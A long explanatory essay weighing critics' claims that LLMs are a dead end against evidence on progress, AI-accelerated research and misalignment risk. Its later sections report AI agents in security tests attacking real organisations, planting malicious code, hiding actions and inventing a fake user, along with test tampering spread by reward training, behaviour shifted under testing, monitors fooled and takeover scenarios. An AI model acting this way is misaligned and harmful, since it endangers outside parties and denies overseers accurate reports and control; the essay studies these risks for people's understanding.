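The contents of the neurosymbolic column depend more on how "neurosymbolic" and "LLM" are defined than on evidence. Under the table's rule, AlphaProof is an LLM because it starts from a pretrained language model, and without it the column is almost empty. If every LLM that can run code counts as neurosymbolic, the approach Marcus proposed has already succeeded.

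Learning from experience has done better than arguments about LLMs might suggest. DeepMind's AlphaTensor and AlphaDev treated the search for an algorithm as a game, with a reward for saving operations, and found methods that people had missed. This is what Sutton says such systems should do. But people had to design a separate game for each problem, and neither system could do anything else. In 2025 the LLM-based AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to multiply some matrices, and it worked on many other problems.

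Driving cannot be credited to any single approach, because Waymo has used both a language model and a world model in development. The sample-efficiency row is also hard to interpret. Program synthesis needs only two or three examples because researchers have already given it the right concepts, and an LLM that learns a new game in a few minutes has already been trained on trillions of words.

Language models differ most clearly from the proposed successors in their breadth, which now extends beyond mathematics and code. The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that LLMs might be the wrong tool for predicting social and political events. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), reporting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a leading forecasting tournament. No program can check a forecast when the model makes it, so it has to be checked later against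 the outcome.

### What language models absorbed

The results in the LLM column are strong partly because of methods that critics had recommended. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show how much reinforcement learning added. They give each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and its score on an index that combines many benchmarks.

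GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3's was 0.902, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But GPT-4o scored 127 on the index, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning with nearly unchanged pretraining therefore raised scores more than better pretraining did without reinforcement learning.

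The wider trend fits this. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later.

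LLMs alone were not enough, so developers added what was missing, and LLMs absorbed it. Critics can cite the first fact and their opponents the second, so the useful evidence is what people said before each addition. A simple test would give a critic one point for naming the missing ingredient in advance and another for correctly judging whether an LLM could absorb it.

Sutton deserves credit for naming RL, but not for predicting that it would be added to LLMs, because he thought they were the wrong place to start. LeCun deserves credit for neither. In his 2024 Harvard lecture he advised researchers to abandon RL in favour of planning with a world model, and to use RL only when planning failed. Hassabis deserves credit for predicting both search during use and its addition to LLMs, since he said in early 2024 that large models would need planning on top. Chollet also named search, but he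 expected it to be very hard to add, and o3 arrived six months later. Marcus deserves credit for predicting that tools that run code would be added to LLMs, since he wrote in 2023 that a hybrid might well work.

LeCun's claim about images is harder to judge. He was early to say that text alone was not enough, but he called the image components of LLMs "hacks", and the biggest advances since then have been in mathematics and programming, where images matter least. Developers have not yet made LLMs retain what they learn during use, so Sutton could still be right both about this gap and about the need for a different kind of network to fill it.

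Developers did not have to build into LLMs some components that researchers once thought essential. An excerpt from Robert Wright's *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) describes the earlier belief that people would have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine explicitly. LLMs learn to represent meanings without starting from anything like a dictionary.

By this test, the critics were much better at identifying what LLMs lacked than at judging whether LLMs could acquire it. This supports the weaker claim that larger pretraining runs would not be enough, and counts against the claim that LLMs are a dead end.

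### How much of the progress was scaling

Kaplan, who helped write the 2020 paper that popularised scaling laws for language models, said in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so these models used less than five times as much computation.

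backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes RL. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

Algorithmic progress here means anything that gets a better model from the same amount of computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated its speed by first combining 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F and the quality of its algorithms b:

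C = k log F + b

Models in the same family share their algorithms and data, so comparing them shows how much computation helps by itself. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, depending on which LLaMA family k is taken from. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so on the central estimate better algorithms account for just over half of that improvement. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests the share is perhaps 60% or 80%. These shares all depend on the scale used, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures equal steps of ability.

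Much of what counts as algorithmic progress may be better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's published training methods and each year's public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year, far below the sixfold estimate.

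The two results measure different things. Patel and Han tested only pretraining, with at most 10¹⁹ operations, so they left out RL and any method that helps mainly at large scale. They think better model designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that engineers work hard to keep ever-larger clusters running efficiently, but the result looks like growth in computation.

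Algorithms also cost computation to discover, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research computation⁰·⁴⁵

Doubling computation makes progress about 37% faster if the amount of labour stays the same. This is why Kaplan can say that algorithms dominated and still call computation perhaps the most important resource.

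"Scaling" is a poor description of what happened after 2022, because companies also developed new methods. LeCun and Marcus were right that making the same model bigger would not be enough. But the predictions that LLMs were a dead end were wrong, because most of the new methods improved LLMs instead of replacing them.

### Unequal budgets

The successors' supporters can fairly object that LLMs have had far more money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. The largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), though not all of that is for LLMs.

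AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have raised $2.13 billion between them, enough to cover about 16 days of OpenAI's computing budget. Part of that budget goes to running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and training and $2.7 billion on running its models for users. If OpenAI divides its spending the same way, the two start-ups' funds would cover about 26 days of its computation for research and training.

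The usual reply is that the successors have had decades to produce results. TD learning dates from the 1980s, and symbolic methods dominated AI for most of its first thirty years. Japan's government spent roughly $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on computers designed for logic programs. Google, Meta and Nvidia have also had plenty of computing power for world models and RL. But neural networks also had decades of disappointing results before better chips and more data made them work, so a slow start does not rule out later success.

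LLMs attracted investment because they improved predictably when they were small and cheap. Using ten times as much computation, with no change in method, raises an LLM's score on Ho and colleagues' scale by almost half the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. No proposed successor has shown a similar gain across so many kinds of task. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, training on eleven times as many videos raised average accuracy by one percentage point.

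However, small experiments can underestimate a successor. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements have little effect or even hurt performance in small training runs, but help more as the runs grow. A successor could therefore perform no better than an LLM when both are trained with 10²⁰ operations, yet outperform it at 10²⁵.

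The start-ups can now afford to test whether their systems improve with scale. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. AMI's funding would pay for seven such runs, though LLM companies also spend heavily on experiments and data beforehand. If AMI publishes a scaling curve that stays flat up to that size, lack of money will no longer be a good explanation for the poor results.

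### Todd's scores and the critics' records

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that asks the same questions of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Todd used these groups' typical forecasts, mostly on benchmarks and revenue.

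| Group | Todd's verdict |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the public | Much too slow |
| AI experts | Too slow, but closer |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too optimistic |

Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it was $100 billion by July. The forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment.

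AI progressed in mathematics much faster than most researchers expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about 28 years before that date.

Company leaders' forecasts look much worse when each is marked as a hit or a miss. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of high-profile public predictions, finds that only one of five settled forecasts came true. Its misses include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18. This explains much of the difference, because a scorecard with fixed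 deadlines counts a forecast as wrong even if it came true only a few months late.

Todd does not score the critics of LLMs as a group, but when they were wrong, they mostly underestimated progress, as everyone else did. Marcus called a July 2025 forecast of AI's progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy", but it came true within about 15 months. Chollet doubted that an LLM would soon reach 80% on ARC, and he was wrong by a much smaller margin than the median researcher was on mathematics. LeCun claimed that no text-only model would learn what happens to an object on a moving table, and he was proved wrong within about a year.

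Marcus did better than some company leaders when he forecast that agents would stay unreliable in 2025 and that AGI would not arrive that year. LeCun and Sutton have mostly claimed that LLMs will reach a limit without naming a score or task that would mark it, so Todd's method has nothing to compare those claims with.

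## Whether language models could find their own successor

The prediction that LLMs will not reach AGI could be true and still matter little. Even if LLMs never learn to keep new skills, or never understand the physical world, they might become good enough at AI research to design a system that does, and AGI might still arrive soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and developing its own successor. The company wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

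The argument assumes that programs can check the results of most AI research, that there is enough computing power for the experiments, and that no step requires the ability LLMs lack. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because learning from experience may be both what LLMs lack and what makes a good researcher. However, a designer does not always need the ability it is trying to build, since people designed aircraft without being able to fly.

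### Research that a program can score

Some of the proposed missing parts are easy to test. A researcher can test a fix for loss of plasticity by training a network on 2,000 tasks in a row and seeing whether its accuracy falls. A domestic robot is harder to test because it has to work in real homes. A small experiment also may not show whether a new design will keep improving at a much larger scale.

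AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that uses an LLM to modify programs and keeps the best-scoring versions, shows what LLMs can do when their output can be scored automatically. In May 2025, DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice requires. It also sped up part of the training of Gemini, DeepMind's own LLM, which cut the total training time by 1%.

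Other systems have searched for new network designs. In July 2025, "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery" reported that the LLM agents in a system called ASI-Arch had run 1,773 experiments and found 106 promising alternatives to the standard transformer. The networks were small, and because they still predicted tokens, they were new kinds of LLM.

LLMs have also helped design and train neural networks that are not LLMs. In 2023, a method called EvoPrompting used an LLM to write and modify the code for graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. Its designs beat the best existing ones on 21 of 30 tests of algorithmic reasoning. The same year, Nvidia's Eureka used GPT-4 to write reward functions for training simulated robots, most of which worked better than those written by human experts. In both cases people chose the problem and the kind of network,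 and neither result was a candidate for general intelligence.

How far this extends depends on how much of the remaining research is as easy to score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. These estimates imply that the time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the companies' typical work.

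### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure research judgement separately from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The model then chooses what to try next. The Coder was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100 processor, to be used within five days.

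The eight tasks included selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. The experts worked through the same Coder and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 processor-hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

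Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, although it refused one of the eight tasks. This is a strong result because the model's average over six runs was compared with the best result from several people. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computation they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Models are getting much faster at matching the experts but improving more slowly at surpassing them, which may matter more for finding a successor.

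Because the Coder is fixed, the main test doesn't measure whether a model can carry out its own ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this with Opus 4.8, which scored 0.80 when it did everything itself and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. The study also doesn't rule out that the Coder is better at building familiar designs than strange ones, in which case the test would penalise the kind of idea that a new paradigm needs.

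Models also received a well-defined problem and a quick, reliable score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

Another Claude model classified 540 final submissions from 18 models to look for original ideas, and did not judge any to contain a structural part missing from the literature. It also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts did no better. Of their submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a known part. It may be hard for either people or models to invent something new in forty processor-hours on a problem chosen by someone else.

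### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal does not test how well a model chooses problems, and results from elsewhere are weaker. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that human researchers would agree with its preferred answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose those answers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by LLMs with what researchers went on to publish in four fields, one of which was world models. The LLMs fell well short of the human researchers. They were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. However, the benchmark rewards agreement with the research community, so a good idea that everyone else had overlooked would score badly. Ideas from LeCun and Sutton would probably score badly for the same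 reason, since both think most of the field is working on the wrong thing.

Long projects are another difficulty. In spring 2026, Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, asked agents to turn research ideas into working code and a written report. The best agent often completed 60–70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the hard tasks perfectly. The models Ai2 tested are now more than one generation old.

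### Computing power for experiments

An unlimited supply of AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments. In the model of research described earlier, where labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computation 0.45, ten times as much labour with the same hardware makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 12.6 times as fast. The formula may overstate these gains because it sets no limit on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

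LLM companies have the hardware to test a successor. At the price estimated earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 0.3% of OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026. Companies can also redirect their hardware quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when new security rules restricted work on the Astra model in August, Astra's share of the processors used for RL experiments fell by 59% in one week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If further work on LLMs stopped being worthwhile, a company could presumably move its processors to other designs in much the same way.

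### Speed-up inside the companies

The companies' own figures show that they use AI heavily, but that it does much less without human help. By August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

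Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a perfect AI coder would have a limited effect by itself. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes their coding ten times faster, they get only 1.8 times as much done.

The best outside estimate comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence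 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that guess. Globaia, summarising the assessment, reports that AI was mainly helping human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

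Even so, a doubling of the pace of progress implies that AI is helping researchers a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be arriving two to three times as fast. Researchers' labour is only one input to finding those algorithms, so it must have become four to nine times as effective. She settles on roughly ten times, because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, but METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of the company's staff was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing.

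This is evidence about how quickly AI can improve LLMs, where the methods are familiar and the benchmarks already exist. AI may not speed up the search for a different kind of system as much.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, the member who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

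They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the levels of automation Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's own model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

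The METR assessment had the most influence. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3. Several of the methods in the table use data from Anthropic, so the agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

The February 2027 date is also weak because it relies on extreme runs of a model that had just proved badly wrong. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%, and the date comes from keeping only the runs that match that speed-up. Lifland and colleagues discuss why the model was wrong but reach no firm conclusion.

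The group has also overestimated the speed of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised that estimate to about 75%.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the AI Futures Project's August model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the ability to choose good problems improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments.

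### How the critics could reply

Chollet has said that LLMs generalise only locally. If he is right, one could infer that they cannot find a paradigm outside their training data. The lack of invented parts in TasteVal fits this view.

But the successors the critics propose are already described in the training data. LeCun has published the JEPA design, Sutton has outlined OaK, and researchers have written about program synthesis and neurosymbolic systems for decades. If one of these proposals is right, an LLM would only need to get an existing idea working by combining and modifying known parts over many experiments, which is close to what TasteVal measures. Chollet's reply is much stronger if nobody has had the missing idea yet.

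Applied to research, Sutton's case for learning from experience suggests that good taste comes from years of failed experiments, which a model with fixed weights cannot accumulate. TasteVal offers some support for this. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. But an agent that runs training experiments does get the kind of grounded feedback Sutton recommends, and a company can use the results to train its next model.

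LeCun thinks text contains little about the physical world, so he would probably argue that LLMs cannot arrive at physical understanding through reasoning alone. They may not need to, because a researcher can use a world model's success rates to improve it without knowing how a cup feels in the hand. But physical tests are slow. A thousand copies of an LLM cannot make a robot arm finish its trials sooner, and simulators leave out some of what happens in a real kitchen. These limits would delay a successor that depends on robots more than one that learns from recorded video.

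### When a successor might arrive

If LLMs stop improving, the time needed to find a successor depends on whether they have become good researchers first. Suppose human researchers alone would take ten years. If LLMs stall when they can only double the pace of research, finding a successor would take five years. If they can supply ten times as much research labour, it would take a little under three years by the formula above.

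The search for a successor could also begin before progress in LLMs stalls. Companies already use agents to look for better ways to train models, and those agents could look for a way to achieve continual learning, for example. A new design could then take over while benchmark scores were still rising, so outsiders might never see a plateau. They might not notice the change of design either, since companies publish little about how their best models work.

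The critics' case would be much stronger if LLMs stalled at a lower level. Agents that could write code but not choose a research direction would make human researchers more productive, but people would still have to decide which successor to pursue. The delay would then depend largely on whether companies were willing to move money and processors away from LLMs.

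## Whether falling short would lower or raise misalignment risk

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. Safety researchers most fear a takeover, in which AI systems make the important decisions on Earth and people can no longer stop them. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training LLMs on human feedback, gave roughly this definition of takeover in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective at stopping such systems as a private citizen would be at stopping the US military.

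If LLMs never reach AGI, whether a takeover becomes less likely depends on how much harm systems short of AGI can do, and on whether whatever replaces LLMs would be safer or more dangerous.

### More time and weaker systems

If LLMs fall short, AGI will probably arrive later, giving researchers and governments more time to prepare, which they seem to need. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single approach available today has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, a system much better than humans at almost everything. He also doubts that AI companies could keep such a system from being stolen, or that they would notice in time if it started to go wrong. Better security and risk assessment would be useful whatever kind of system comes next.

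But people may not use the extra years well. Governments and investors cut funding for AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after disappointing results. If LLMs stalled, interest in AI safety might fade too, just when researchers were turning to new approaches.

Misaligned systems may also be too limited to take over. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had built by July. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Two months later METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called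 its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

This supports the argument from weakness, but only for models as limited as those of July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

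The prediction that LLMs will not reach AGI leaves open how capable they will become. A system could fail Hassabis's test of rediscovering general relativity and still be able to run a long hacking campaign. LLMs would have to stall soon for their weakness to keep people safe, and the results of 2026 show little sign of that.

### LeCun and the test incidents

LeCun is much less worried. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an October interview with Fortune in which LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems while companies were testing them. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test software, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

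Anthropic's models were responsible for several of the incidents. The company disclosed three in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected, and it attacked real organisations. One model put malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

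Anthropic at first explained the incidents much as LeCun does, describing them in July as closer to operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a criticism that the company also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, blaming the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals".

By September Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue with a task even when it could cause harm.

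To test this, Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence Claude Mythos 5 had seen and reran it from various points in its record. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models always correctly stated first that their surroundings were simulated.

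LeCun is right that better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, and Anthropic agrees. His remark about the instructions is also partly right, since none of the prompts said which systems were off limits and the models never pursued any goal beyond the exercise. But an employee who broke into a neighbouring office because nobody had forbidden it would still have shown poor judgement. One model recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack.

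LeCun's explanation fits less well with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, according to Christiano's account in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the agent hid its actions from a software maintainer, then invented another user to argue that its request was reasonable. Anthropic had found no attempts at concealment in its own four incidents.

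None of this required AGI, the lasting learning that Sutton wants, or the physical understanding that LeCun wants. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have named agents breaking out of containment as a sign that it was time to panic. The incidents are good evidence that systems short of AGI can cause harm, but weak evidence about takeover, since breaking into one company is much easier than defeating a government.

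### Christiano on training by reward

Christiano told his Toronto audience that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. A week later, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and that on the current path there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his three-year estimate is close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. These figures are one expert's judgement, and other experts disagree strongly.

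His reasoning about training matters even to someone who rejects his dates. RL rewards a model for scoring well, not for resembling human writing, so as companies use more RL, the model's behavior depends less on human text and more on the scoring method.

Suppose a coding model is honest in 99% of its attempts and passes the tests in 20% of those. In the other 1% it tampers with the tests, which always works. If developers repeatedly train the model to imitate its successful attempts, cheating makes up about 5% of attempts after the first round of training, 20% after the second and 56% after the third, because cheating is five times as likely to succeed. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a rare habit can spread if the scoring program cannot detect it.

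Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosted the lectures, described human feedback as a temporary fix with the same weakness, since it rewards answers that people like. Better testing may not reveal the problem. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester is looking for.

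Anthropic's investigation gives some reason to doubt how far this has gone. Its researchers found biased reasoning in RL runs, but it did not become more common as training continued. It had also become less common over successive public models, and adding training environments designed to improve alignment reduced it further. So reward training does not have to make a model steadily worse, although the researchers never found what caused the behaviour in Mythos 5.

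### Byrnes on a more dangerous successor

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who proposed the driving test for general learning algorithms, agrees with the critics that LLMs will level off, but he is far more worried than LeCun. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), he puts the chance of doom at 90%. He expects the danger to come from a successor to LLMs that learns more like a brain.

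*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) begins with an old scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes thinks something close to this is likely, though he does not accept every detail. He cites the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as evidence that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, because the cortex can learn anything from hunting to particle physics.

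Byrnes expects the change to be sudden because the new system would not imitate people. LLMs became useful long before they could reason well, because they could reproduce what people had already worked out. A system without that help has to work things out for itself, so it would do little of interest until it was almost as capable as a person. He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. If he is right, governments would get little warning, and rules that apply only to very large data centres might miss the project.

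In the second *Foom & Doom* post, Byrnes argues that such a system would also be harder to align than an LLM. In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict what a person would write, and it then writes what it predicts, so it picks up habits such as apologising or objecting to cruelty. A brain-like system would learn about those habits as facts about people, without necessarily adopting them. It would choose whatever actions it expected to bring the most reward, so any kindness would have to come from the reward. If the reward depends on what people observe, an agent that steals without getting caught gets as much reward as one that never steals. Byrnes thinks most people avoid behaving this way because of inborn social drives, and nobody yet knows how to write those drives as code.

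Some safety methods may also stop working. Developers can read the reasoning an LLM writes before it answers, and other programs can search it for signs of misbehavior. A JEPA planner compares lists of numbers, which are much harder to read. Silver and Sutton acknowledged in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking could make AI harder to interpret.

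Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, replied to the first post in a LessWrong comment. He expects weaker versions of any new approach to appear first, probably in combination with LLMs, making progress more gradual. He also expects someone with a much larger cluster to use the same approach to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer's graphics processor. He therefore thinks the change would probably happen first inside a large company, where outsiders have a better chance of seeing it.

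The history of successors so far mostly supports Greenblatt. World models have improved gradually, and researchers quickly attached them to language models to control robots. AlphaZero is a better precedent for Byrnes, because in 2017 it went from random play to beating the best chess programs within hours. But it used about 5,000 specialised processors to play against itself, and it learned one game with fixed rules.

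Automated research could make the change sudden even if Byrnes is wrong about small teams. According to a comment under Byrnes's short posts on LessWrong, LLMs that could recognise a better approach and switch to it would need far less time to reach superintelligence than LLMs that are superhuman only at trial and error within today's methods. The latter might still need an enormous number of researcher-years.

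The loss of readable reasoning may matter less than it seems, because that reasoning is already unreliable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read what models write as they work, and found that the monitors would have missed the most serious of the four incidents. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated because the model had repeated it so often. Limits on what a system can do, such as isolating it from the internet, do not depend on the kind of neural network it uses.

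If Christiano is right, LLMs would also differ less from their successor. If RL is steadily replacing human habits in LLMs, they may come to share some of the faults Byrnes expects in a brain-like system. The difference would still be large if the successor were an agent like Sutton's, which would learn without human text from the start, but much smaller if it were a world model attached to an LLM.

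### The critics' own views of safety

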